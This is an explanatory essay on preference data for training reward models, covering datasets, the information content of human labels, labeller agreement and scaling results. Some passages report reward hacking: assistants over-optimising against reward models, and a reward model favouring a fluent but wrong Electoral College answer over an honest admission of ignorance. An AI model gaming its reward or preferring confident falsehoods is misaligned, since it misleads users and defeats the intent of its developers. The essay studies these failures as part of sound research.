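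OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback (October 2023) and Nectar (November 2023). Models also wrote UltraFeedback's answers. When using UltraFeedback, developers often pair the answer GPT-4 rated highest for each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Shen and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as a large dataset, with about 300,000 examples, and used it to train reward models with up to 7 billion weights.

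Wang and colleagues accept that GPT-4 judged answers better than poorly supervised workers did, but point out that its mistakes limit the quality of the data. It picks the right answer in 86% of the pairs in the standard RewardBench test, and it tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. OpenAI's terms of use can also keep companies from using GPT-4's judgements in commercial products.

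Some preference pairs can be labelled without a judge. To make Code-Preference-Pairs, a recent dataset, the developers planted bugs in working programs and labelled the correct version as the better one. They removed comments that would have revealed the answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists 8,000 of these pairs among its training data.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a similar method for general answers, pairing deliberately bad answers from a stronger model with good answers from a weaker one. The stronger model wrote the bad answers because otherwise the two answers in each pair would have been too easy to tell apart. The reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of them from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

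### Skywork's 40 million pairs

SynPref-40M, which the Chinese company Skywork AI described in July 2025, gathers existing pairs from more than 40 public sources. A model wrote the prompt, the answers or both in over 99% of them. That figure doesn't measure how many pairs people judged, but the way Liu and colleagues divided the data sets an upper limit. They started with 80,000 pairs and put all remaining pairs that already had a human label into a first stage of checking, which covered fewer than a million pairs. Even if people had judged every pair in both groups, that would be less than 3% of the dataset.

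In the first stage, annotators labelled some of the pairs under detailed guidelines. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled more pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs given as examples for each one. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked for new pairs resembling those it got wrong. They ran this cycle eight times.

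The second stage covered the remaining 39 million or so pairs without human involvement. Reward models and language models checked the existing labels, and 26 million pairs from the whole collection passed. Liu and colleagues then reversed labels among the 14 million rejected pairs and added these to the training data. This further improved the reward model, which suggests that many labels in public datasets favour the worse answer.

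The small human share had a large effect. In an experiment on the first cycle, Liu and colleagues added new pairs to a starting set and measured the reward model's average score on several tests. The score rose by 2.3 points when people filtered the new pairs, but by only 0.1 when language models alone did. The gain also depended heavily on how the people worked, which a count of human labels does not measure. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while the same annotators with guidelines and search tools raised it by 3.2.

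| Dataset | Who judged | Size | Released | One use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers | About 166,000 comparisons | April 2022 | Llama 2's reward models |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Paid annotators | 9,125 pairs, 3 to 5 judges each | October 2024 | Model for HelpSteer3's procedure |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Paid annotators | 40,476 pairs, 3 to 5 judges each | March 2025 | Nemotron-Cascade's reward model |
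| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit voters | 385,000 pairs | 2022 | Llama 2's reward models |
| Arena pairs in PPE | Arena's visitors | 16,000 pairs | October 2024 | Testing reward models |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | About 300,000 examples | October 2023 | Experiments by Shen and colleagues |
| Skywork's earlier set | People and models | 80,000 pairs | October 2024 | Starting point for SynPref-40M |
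| SynPref-40M | Models, for at least 97% | 40 million pairs, 26 million after checking | Described July 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2 |

Work from 2026 still uses the older sets. *RightDiff* (2026), for instance, trains a reward model on 109,000 pairs, including Skywork's 80,000, HelpSteer3 and the programs with planted bugs.

### What stays private, and what labels cost

None of these sets shows what a leading assistant was trained on. Lambert writes in the textbook that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In his lecture, he says "very few" have. He names the HelpSteer sets as the best examples. Wang and colleagues published their guidelines with that data, so the textbook's stricter claim presumably refers to all the human preference data behind a finished model. Meta followed the usual pattern with Llama 2, releasing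 the model but keeping its own comparisons private.

Lambert also writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists to label data, even though they have the strongest models to do the job. This suggests that human judgement is still worth paying for, but it doesn't show how much of it is used for preference comparisons.

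Lambert estimates that collecting preference data well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. A smaller contract costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches of labels for six weeks. The buyer often has to throw away much of the first batches while both sides work out what they want, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions on labels that never reached a final model. The standard terms of these contracts often forbid buyers from publishing the data, even if they want to share it.

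## How much information do the human labels carry?

The rankings that trained InstructGPT's reward model would fit in a file of about 77 kilobytes, not counting the prompts and answers. The assistant's weights fill 350 gigabytes, more than four million times as much. The rankings carry less information than 77 kilobytes could hold, because labellers often disagree, and a model can also store only a fraction of what its file size suggests.

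### Upper limits

A comparison provides one bit if both answers were equally likely to win. More generally, learning that an event with probability p has happened provides −log2(p) bits. The reward model in the earlier example gave answer A a 73% chance of beating B. A vote for A then provides 0.45 bits, while a vote for B, which is more surprising, provides 1.89 bits. If labellers do choose A 73% of the time, the average is 0.84 bits. The average for a choice between two answers can't exceed one bit.

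A ranking can carry more because it has more possible results. Four answers can come in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and nine answers in 362,880. Ranking K answers therefore provides at most log2(K!) bits, which is 4.6 for four answers and 18.5 for nine. Multiplying by the number of labels gives a limit for each project:

| Project | Human labels | Maximum information | Size as a file |
|---|---|---|---|
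| InstructGPT | 33,207 rankings of 4 to 9 answers | 152,000 to 613,000 bits | 19 to 77 kilobytes |
| Anthropic's first assistant | About 162,000 comparisons | 162,000 bits | 20 kilobytes |
| Llama 2, choices only | 1,418,091 comparisons | 1.4 million bits | 177 kilobytes |
| Llama 2, with strength ratings | The same comparisons | 4.3 million bits | 532 kilobytes |

The 642,000 pairs estimated earlier for InstructGPT would carry at most 371,000 bits.

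InstructGPT's limits are slightly too low because Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labellers to tie answers of similar quality. With ties allowed, there are 75 ways to rank four answers and about 7.1 million ways to rank nine. This raises the limits to 6.2 and 22.8 bits per ranking, and the highest possible total to 756,000 bits, or 94 kilobytes. The reward model never trained on the tied pairs, but a pair's absence from the data still shows that it was a tie.

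Llama 2 has two rows because Meta's annotators also rated the strength of each preference on a four-point scale. Two choices with four strengths make eight possible results, or at most 3 bits. The true figure is probably lower, since annotators are unlikely to have used all eight equally often. Meta also collected safety labels (Touvron et al.), which add at most another 1.5 bits, on average, to each safety comparison.

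OpenAI's formula for training the reward model includes only the labellers' rankings of answers, but the labellers also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered up to eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violence or gave harmful advice. These extra labels could in theory hold more information than the rankings, although most of the yes-or-no answers must have been easy to predict.

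### What disagreement takes away

Two people who judge the same pair often choose different answers. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, when tossing coins would have produced 50%. To convert an agreement rate into bits, suppose that every pair has a right choice, that each judge makes the wrong one with probability e, and that judges make their mistakes independently. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong:

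agreement rate = (1 − e)² + e²

An agreement rate of 72.6% gives e = 0.164, so about one label in six would be wrong. The information left in each label is:

bits per label = 1 + e log2(e) + (1 − e) log2(1 − e)

A label carries 1 bit if judges never make mistakes and 0 bits if they guess at random. At an error rate of e = 0.164, it carries 0.36 bits. One wrong label in six removes nearly two thirds of the information because nobody knows which labels are wrong. If rankings lose the same share, which is only a rough assumption, InstructGPT's rankings carry between 54,000 and 219,000 bits.

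Anthropic reported lower agreement, about 63% between its researchers and its workers, which gives e = 0.245 and 0.20 bits per label. At that rate, the 162,000 comparisons carry about 32,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes. However, Bai and colleagues measured agreement on only about 320 comparisons, and suspected the sample was poor because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

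The calculation also assumes that researchers and workers are equally reliable. If the researchers had made no mistakes, the workers would have been wrong 37% of the time. Each label would then carry 0.05 bits, and all 162,000 together would carry one kilobyte. But a researcher and a worker may also disagree because they mean different things by "helpful", which Anthropic let the workers define.

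Other studies found similar agreement rates. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, collected four judgements for each pair of answers from native English speakers with degrees. Agreement averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports that pairs of annotators scored 0.72 for agreement on which answer was better, with half a point given when only one of them called a tie. They agreed 84% of the time on whether a single answer was acceptable, but the researchers still saw a large amount of subjectivity in the results. These studies measured agreement differently, so their figures don't convert directly into bits.

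A single error rate is the easiest assumption to improve, because some pairs are obvious and others are nearly impossible to separate. At the opposite extreme, labellers would agree perfectly on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. An overall agreement rate of 72.6% would then mean that 45% of the pairs were obvious, and labels would carry 0.45 bits on average instead of 0.36. Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs gives a figure between these two, as long as mistakes are independent.

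Meta's results suggest that pairs do vary a great deal in difficulty. Its helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotator on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs where the annotator had called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% where the annotator had called the difference negligible or was unsure. Touvron and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on close pairs partly to annotators' subjectivity, and say annotators also agreed with each other less on them.

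Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. Anthropic's workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Two workers who are both fooled by a false address will agree, and the formula counts their agreement as evidence that both are right. A high agreement rate therefore does not by itself show that the workers judged well.

Disagreement may also reflect a real difference in preferences. Suppose that labellers never make mistakes, but that 83.6% of them prefer one answer in each pair and 16.4% prefer the other. Two labellers picked at random would again agree 72.6% of the time. A developer could then learn from each label exactly which answer that labeller prefers, but would get only weak evidence of what most people prefer. Asking each labeller about the same pair twice would help to separate the two explanations, because people who make random mistakes should sometimes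 contradict themselves, while people with stable tastes should give the same answer again.

### Demonstrations, prompts and guidelines

Demonstrations probably carried more information than the rankings, even though OpenAI collected far fewer of them. When a model trains on an answer that a person wrote, each token provides −log2(p) bits, where p is the probability the model had given it. The demonstrations averaged 38 tokens for prompts written by contractors and 88 for prompts from customers, so the 12,725 used in training contain about 555,000 tokens. Assuming 2 bits per token, a plausible figure for a strong language model on ordinary text, the total is 1.1 million bits, roughly two to seven times the limit for the rankings.

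This estimate is sensitive to the assumed number of bits per token. At 1 bit per token, the demonstrations would carry about 555,000 bits, which is within the range for the rankings. OpenAI also sometimes built several examples from the same instruction, which would reduce the total. Llama 2's demonstrations probably carried more bits than its comparisons too. If we assume its 27,540 answers averaged 200 tokens, they would carry 11 million bits at 2 bits per token, compared with at most 4.3 million for the comparisons and their strength ratings.

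Many of these bits record choices that make no difference to the quality of the answer. A labeller explaining the moon landing might write "astronauts" or "people", "rocket" or "spaceship", and the model learns from each choice. A comparison has far fewer bits, but all of them concern which answer the labeller preferred.

The prompts contain still more text. Those in the reward model's training set averaged 199 tokens, so at 2 bits per token they hold about 13 million bits in total, over 20 times the upper limit for the rankings. The prompts determine what the preferences are about, though they don't directly show which answers people prefer. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of InstructGPT's prompts, and classification and question answering only about 18%, so most of the labellers' effort went into judging free-form text. If OpenAI had collected the same number of rankings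 on public tests of language models, which consist largely of classification and question answering, the number of bits would have been similar but the assistant would have learned something different.

Guidelines reach the reward model only through the labels, so they don't add to the total information it receives, but a small change in them can alter a large share of the labels. For example, OpenAI's decision to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training is one bit of instruction. Reversing it could have changed the label on every prompt where the most helpful answer was also the riskier one. Other rules were much narrower. Under one, labellers in the final evaluations were not to reward an answer for assuming that "football" meant the American game.

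### Labels and weights

InstructGPT's 175 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up 2.8 trillion bits, which is 4.6 million to 18 million times the table's limits for the rankings. Even the reward model, with 6 billion weights, takes up over 150,000 times as much space as the rankings that trained it.

File size overstates how much information a model stores, because many different settings of the weights produce almost the same behaviour. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured capacity by training small language models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The researchers calculated how many bits each model saved when used to encode its training data, and trained on larger and larger datasets until the saving stopped growing. The models stored about 3.6 bits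 per weight.

Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. At 3.6 bits per weight, InstructGPT could hold about 630 billion bits, still a million times the highest limit in the table for its rankings.

That figure extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The models for which Morris and colleagues list capacities have between 80,000 and 6.9 million weights, so InstructGPT is about 25,000 times as large as the biggest of them. The result also depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar test in which small models stored only about 0.8 bits per weight when memorising random labels. The researchers caution that this is the most their models stored in those runs, not an upper limit for models of that design. But even at 0.8 bits per weight, InstructGPT could hold over 200,000 times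 as much information as its rankings could carry.

The labels therefore cannot have supplied more than a tiny fraction of what the weights contain, and a reward model has plenty of room to memorise its training data. At 3.6 bits per weight, 170,000 weights could store 613,000 bits, and OpenAI's reward model had 35,000 times that many weights. This helps to explain why the overfitting described earlier returned when Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on the rankings more than once.

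### Labels and behaviour space

The labels also carry little information compared with what it would take to specify a model's answers. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257^100, or about 10^470, possible answers of 100 tokens, and picking out one of them takes 1,562 bits. All of InstructGPT's rankings together could specify at most about 390 such answers.

This understates how much the labels can specify, because almost all of those 10^470 answers are gibberish that a base model would never produce. At 2 bits per token, a plausible 100-token answer takes about 200 bits to specify, so the rankings could specify roughly 3,000 answers, which is still fewer than one for every ten prompts in the training set.

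Counting the possible prompts leads to the same conclusion. A quarter of the prompts in the reward model's training set had 20 tokens or fewer. If a typical 20-token prompt also carries 2 bits per token, there are about 2^40, or a trillion, plausible prompts of that length. Recording one independent decision for each, such as whether to answer or refuse, would take about a trillion bits for these short prompts alone, well over a million times what the rankings could hold.

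But these decisions are not independent. Whether an assistant should explain tides to a child is closely related to whether it should explain the moon landing, and a model that treats similar prompts alike needs far fewer bits. The calculation therefore rules out the labels having specified the assistant's behaviour case by case, but does not show how much they determined through general rules.

### How one bit can change every answer

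If a model could already behave in two ways, either continuing any text as it might continue on a web page or answering as a helpful assistant, one bit would be enough to choose between them. Changing that bit would change the answer to nearly every prompt, including prompts that no labeller has seen.

Human labels could set this switch very quickly. Suppose both positions seem equally likely at first, and each label favours the right one with probability 0.836, the figure calculated for InstructGPT's labellers. Each label then multiplies the odds in favour of its position by 0.836/0.164, or about 5.1. Once one position leads by five labels, the odds in its favour are about 3,500 to 1. Reaching that lead takes seven or eight labels on average, so the remaining 33,000 prompts would be unnecessary.

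The switch shows that the number of bits in the labels limits how many different models they can produce, but not how different those models are from each other. If developers change nothing but the labels, n bits of labels can lead to at most 2^n models. InstructGPT's rankings could in principle select from 2^613,000 models, a number with about 185,000 digits. What those models are like depends on everything else, including the base model, the demonstrations and the training algorithm.

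A real base model has no such labelled switch, and turning one into an assistant involves more than a single choice. The number of bits needed depends on how much of the assistant the base model already contains. Researchers can estimate how much it contains by measuring task complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the model's help.

### Why reward-model scores add nothing about people

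If each of the reward model's 256,000 scores for InstructGPT's answers is a 16-bit number, they total 4.1 million bits, several times as many as the rankings could carry. These bits should not be added to the human total, because the scores depend on the reward model's starting weights, its training data and the answers it reads, and nobody consults the labellers again. However many scores the model produces, they can contain no information about the labellers' preferences that was missing from the rankings. This follows from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing data can lose information about its source but cannot create any.

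The same applies to the algorithm Meta used for most of Llama 2's RLHF. For each prompt, the assistant generated several answers, the reward model scored them, and Meta trained the assistant on the highest-scoring one as if it were a demonstration.

The assistant can still learn things from the reward model's scores that the labellers never provided, because those scores also draw on the reward model's earlier training. OpenAI started with a small GPT-3 and trained it on nine public datasets, mainly tests of question answering and reasoning, before training it on any rankings. If the reward model gives a high score to a correct statement about tides, its information about tides probably came from that earlier text. It needed to learn from the rankings only that people prefer correct statements.

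### Bits per training sample

Since 2025, AI researchers have debated a similar calculation for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) gives a precise version of the main claim. If a model makes k attempts at a problem and a program marks each one right or wrong, the marks provide at most k bits, and fewer if the results were predictable. The text of the attempts contains many more bits, but the model wrote it, and most of it is noise for the purposes of the task.

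Demonstrations can provide much more information. Suppose the right answer is a single word that the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000. Showing the model that word provides about 10 bits. Marking one of its own guesses provides about 0.01 bits on average, because the guess will almost certainly be wrong. The difference in computing can be even larger, because a model may write over 10,000 tokens of reasoning to receive a single mark, whereas in pre-training it learns something from nearly every token. If bits limit how much a model can learn, reinforcement learning should improve a narrower range of skills than pre-training does for the same amount of computing.

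One reply is that some bits are more useful than others. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* points out that a mark depends only on success, so over many attempts it will be associated only with the features that matter. A demonstration doesn't indicate which details matter, so the model has to absorb them all. The researchers suggest this is why reinforcement learning can work better than imitation when training is limited to changing very few weights. Another reply is that the one-bit limit applies only if the program marks the whole attempt once, and that marking each step separately raises the limit.

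A mark can change billions of weights at once without carrying more than one bit. The changes are calculated from the attempt and the mark, and the attempt came from the model, so only the mark adds new information about the right answer.

A preference label that picks the better of two answers carries at most one bit, however long the answers are. These labels are also slow to collect. WebGPT's contractors spent roughly 3,600 hours on comparisons that produced at most 34,000 bits, or about 4 kilobytes, even counting ties as a third outcome.

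The argument about computing costs applies less easily to RLHF. In reinforcement learning with a checking program, each new attempt provides new information about the task, so a developer can get more information by paying for more computing. In RLHF, extra attempts provide only more scores from the same reward model, so a developer who wants to learn more about what people prefer has to ask more people or ask better questions.

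A program's marks are most informative on problems that the model solves half the time, because the result is hardest to predict there and the program is reliable. Difficulty is a less reliable guide to which human comparisons are informative, because a comparison can also be hard to predict when people have no clear preference. On Meta's closest pairs, the reward model was right 54.7% of the time. If both answers were equally likely to win, its predictions captured only about 0.006 bits of information about each choice. On the clearest pairs, where it was right 80.7% of the time, they captured at least 0.29 bits, nearly 50 times as much.

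Meta changed its method accordingly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annotators again rated the strength of each preference on a four-point scale, but that Meta trained only on pairs in the top two categories. For some prompts, Meta also had an edited version of the preferred answer, which it ranked above both originals. An edit includes new text as well as a judgement, so it can provide many more bits than a choice between two answers.

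## How do reward models generalise from few labels, and does adding labels help?

InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion weights but learned from only 33,207 rankings. A model that size trained from scratch on so few examples would normally memorise them and fail on anything new. Yet OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of labellers who had contributed no training data almost as accurately as those of labellers who had.

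### Why larger models do not need more labels

The pretrained language model inside a reward model converts text into a long list of numbers, and the final layer computes a weighted sum of them. Only this layer starts with random weights, though training usually adjusts the rest of the model too. If the numbers already reflect whether an answer is polite, relevant or correct, the labels only have to show how much people value each quality.

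Without pretraining, the labels would have to supply those distinctions as well. Filling 6 billion weights at the 3.6 bits each that Morris and colleagues measured would take about 21.6 billion bits. At the estimated 0.2 bits per label for Anthropic's workers, that would require about 108 billion labels.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton directly tested how a reward model's size affects the number of labels it needs. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's reward model in place of people. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with it, labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and used these labels to train and test reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights.

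With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than guessing. With more, all improved except two with fewer than 3 million weights, whose accuracy stayed close to chance. Larger models generally improved faster. The largest model had about a thousand times as many weights as the smallest one that improved, but it did not need a thousand times as many labels. Gao and colleagues found it interesting that large models did not need far fewer comparisons than small ones to start improving, but warned that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

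They also checked whether the small datasets had given the models too little training. Training four times on the same data made no difference to the final result, but training once on four times as much data helped substantially. The models lacked information about the judge's preferences that repeating the same data could not provide.

### Finding one disposition in a million

Suppose a reward model could adopt any of a million dispositions, or general rules for scoring answers. One might be to prefer the more detailed answer, and another to prefer the answer that admits what it doesn't know. If all of them are equally likely before training, the one the developers want has a prior probability of one in a million. Singling it out takes:

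log2(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits

This is like a guessing game in which each yes-or-no answer halves the number of candidates, from a million to 500,000, then to 250,000. At 0.2 bits per label, getting 20 bits takes about 100 labels. If the prior probability were one in a trillion, only about 200 labels would be needed, because the number of labels grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

Nobody knows the prior probability of a real disposition. The calculation also assumes that each label splits the remaining candidates evenly, but real labels are much less efficient because most rules favour the same answer in most pairs. For example, a rule to answer every question as asked and a rule to point out false assumptions differ only on questions with false premises. If one prompt in 1,000 has a false premise, the labels on the other 999 carry no information about which rule people prefer.

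At the error rate estimated for Anthropic's workers (24.5%), it takes about ten labels on false-premise prompts, on average, before the right rule has five more labels in its favour than the other. The odds that it is the right one are then about 280 to 1. Getting those ten labels from ordinary prompts would take about 10,000 labels in total.

Even if each label split the candidate rules evenly, 100 labels would barely be enough to identify the right one, and being confident about it would take more. Training adjusts a single set of weights a little at a time rather than crossing rules off a list, so it may use the labels inefficiently. If labellers all make the same mistake, extra labels strengthen the evidence for the wrong rule.

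Gao and colleagues found a threshold of 2,000 comparisons. These contained no random errors, so they could carry up to 2,000 bits, 100 times as many as the example requires. At the 0.36 bits per label estimated for InstructGPT, carrying 2,000 bits would take about 5,600 human comparisons.

### New labellers, languages and code

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models learn more than the tastes of particular people. They divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four, holding out each group in turn for testing. The models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of held-out labellers 69.6% of the time.

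Reward models are more accurate than these figures suggest, because the labellers they are compared with also make mistakes. If each labeller is wrong 16.4% of the time, as their disagreements suggested, even a perfect reward model would match a labeller on only 83.6% of pairs. Under the same assumption, a model that matches new labellers 69.6% of the time chooses the right answer about 79% of the time, compared with 83.6% for an individual labeller.

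The held-out group had passed the same screening test and followed the same guidelines, so this experiment gives little evidence about people with very different views. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate, unscreened group from the same suppliers to judge the finished assistant. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did.

InstructGPT also followed some kinds of instructions that were very rare in its training data. When the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more French writing exercises, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When they asked what a list did in a short program, GPT-3 gave four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT answered that the list stored binomial coefficients.

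Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how often this worked, and they noticed that InstructGPT often answered instructions in other languages in English. InstructGPT had also trained on demonstrations, so the reward model may not be the only cause. Still, very few of the labels can have been about French stories or code, especially since OpenAI generally told labellers to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge.

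### Where reward models went wrong

InstructGPT handled false premises badly. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believed eating a sock helped the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected the cause was that few training prompts contained false premises. They thought that collecting prompts on which the assistant failed could greatly reduce such mistakes.

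Anthropic's reward model made a different error, preferring polished, misleading answers to admissions of ignorance. Bai and colleagues tested it on pairs of answers intended to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it chose correctly in 86% of them. Another research group reported that the average person scored 75% on the same test. The model was confidently wrong on three pairs, and it made this error in all three.

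In the worst example, a user asks how American presidential elections work, and the reward model strongly prefers a fluent explanation of the Electoral College with the wrong numbers to an answer in which the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests searching on Google. The explanation claims that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of their votes. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.

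Bai and colleagues point out that Anthropic's researchers wrote the false answer, whereas the reward model had trained only on answers written by language models. If unfamiliar text was the problem, a wider variety of answers in the training data might solve it. But Anthropic's workers also did little fact-checking, so the reward model may have correctly learned that they liked answers that sounded informed. In that case, more labels from the same workers would make the problem worse, and the developers would need labellers who checked the facts.

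Reward models can also apply what they have learned too broadly. Bai and colleagues trained some reward models only on helpfulness comparisons and others only on harmlessness comparisons, then tested each kind on the other's data. Both did much worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so they had learned definite rules and applied them where people wanted the opposite. For example, a reward model trained only for helpfulness presumably scores a detailed plan for a bank robbery above a refusal.

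Training on a mixture of both kinds of label solved this problem. The larger reward models did better on both tests and were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. Adding only helpfulness labels could not have solved it, because those labels included no examples in which the less obliging answer was better.

### What each doubling adds

The developers who measured reward-model accuracy found that it kept rising with more data, but more and more slowly. Bai and colleagues trained their models in a single pass over the data, so they could track accuracy as the number of comparisons grew. The relationship was roughly log-linear, so each doubling of the data added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons would help about as much as going from 80,000 to 160,000.

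Shen and colleagues cite a similar result from Stiennon and colleagues, who estimated that each doubling of the data for summaries, up to 65,000 comparisons, added about 1.1 points of accuracy. At that rate, going from Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons to Llama 2's 1.4 million would add about 3.4 points. This is only a rough illustration, because the rate varies between datasets.

Meta trained reward models of several sizes for Llama 2 as weekly batches of preference labels arrived. More data and larger models generally improved accuracy, and the curves had not levelled off by the end of the project. Returns could still have been diminishing, because on a log-linear curve accuracy keeps rising but each equal gain requires doubling the total number of labels.

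More accurate reward models should produce better assistants, but an assistant also searches for answers whose scores are too high. Gao and colleagues measured this by asking the original judge to score answers chosen by the reward models they had trained on its preferences. In one method, called best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The judge's score followed a simple curve:

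R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α sets how quickly the judge's score rises at first, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation pulls it back down. The score peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β), and then falls. If extra labels halved β without changing α, the peak score would double, and the assistant could reach twice the d before the score started to fall. Gao and colleagues found that more data raised the judge's scores and reduced over-optimisation, but they found no simple formula relating α and β to the number of labels.

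Anthropic observed over-optimisation against reward models trained on human labels. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant to score highly on one reward model and used the other to check its progress. The two models gave similar scores for about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. By then, some of the apparent improvement depended on which half of the labels the reward model was trained on.

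### A formula for the best possible gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose the missing formula for the amount of data. They prove that in a simplified model the average improvement in an answer's true score cannot exceed:

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the maximum KL divergence allowed, σ measures how much the quality of answers varies, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in brackets sets the limit, so adding labels doesn't raise it when K is small, and letting the assistant move further from its starting point doesn't raise it when there are few labels.

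The data term comes from counting answers. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and even labels that revealed the exact quality of each one could do no better than picking the best. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of n random answers exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 ln n), which grows extremely slowly with n.

To test the formula, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the judge. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights, on 600 to 300,000 of its labels, then measured the largest improvement that best-of-n sampling could achieve with each one on new prompts. For the smallest model trained on error-free labels, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the results, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M.

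The exact shape of the curve is less certain. An ordinary logarithmic curve explained 99.0% of the variation, and for the smallest model a statistical test did not distinguish it from the square-root curve. The square-root curve fitted better for the larger models when the labels had no errors. When the judge's choices were random enough to change 33.6% of the labels, both curves still fitted well.

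Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. Going from Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons to Llama 2's 1.4 million raises it by about 9%. These percentages don't directly predict how much an assistant improves, since the fitted curves also include a constant.

A more basic difficulty with applying the theory to reward models is that it treats each answer's quality as independent of the others, so comparing two explanations of the moon landing reveals nothing about a third. Real reward models are useful because they can score answers nobody has compared. The good fit may therefore have a different cause from the one in the proof. The experiment also added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so its smallest dataset covered two prompts and its largest 1,000. Some of the gain may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues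 leave tests with human preferences for future work.

### More labels or more practice?

Collecting more labels for a reward model seems to have a different effect from giving the assistant more prompts to train on. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested both in *Does RLHF Scale?*, training more than 20 models of up to about 200 billion weights on general conversation, mathematics and programming.

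More training data made their reward models better at picking the best of several answers. New prompts helped more than new answers to the same prompts. During reinforcement learning, by contrast, the assistant improved quickly at first and then gained little from further data, even as its scores from the reward model kept rising. With a reward model of 9 billion weights and four answers per prompt, the assistant's average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding rose from 50.7 to 52.3.

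Hou and colleagues recommend gathering as much varied data as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of good prompts for training the assistant. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) overstates the case against collecting labels when it cites this research as suggesting that even much more preference data brings insignificant gains. Too many prompts, however, can do harm. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that overall performance fell noticeably when newly collected prompts rose from 10% of the total to 20% or 50%, and suggests that good prompts are scarce.

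### When a small dataset beats a large one

Shen and colleagues compared four public preference datasets by size, tolerance of wrong labels and how much the two answers in each pair differed. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion weights on each dataset. More data usually improved accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset. The gain was largest for SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, averaging 2.4% to 4.7% for each doubling of the data, depending on the model.

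On RewardBench, which tests reward models on conversation, reasoning and safety, adding data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. UltraFeedback worked best for conversation, Anthropic's comparisons for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. In one case, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 of Anthropic's. A developer who wants a safer assistant may gain more from a small set of relevant labels than from a much larger general set.

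OpenAI had seen something similar when it trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks. Labellers liked the resulting models slightly less than the one trained on OpenAI's 12,725 demonstrations. The public examples were worked tasks rather than preferences, but they also did not match what customers asked for.

Shen and colleagues reversed some of the labels to test tolerance of errors, and concluded that accuracy is largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. With 30% reversed, most of their models kept more than 90% of their best accuracy, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data kept only 78.9%. If that model's best accuracy had been 70%, for example, it would have fallen to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

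Reversing some labels can make a reward model less confident without changing how it ranks answers. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B. If a developer reverses 30% of the labels at random, A wins (0.9 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 66% of the time. Most labels still favour A, so a reward model with enough data will rank the pair correctly. Shen and colleagues observed the same effect, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50% as they reversed more labels.

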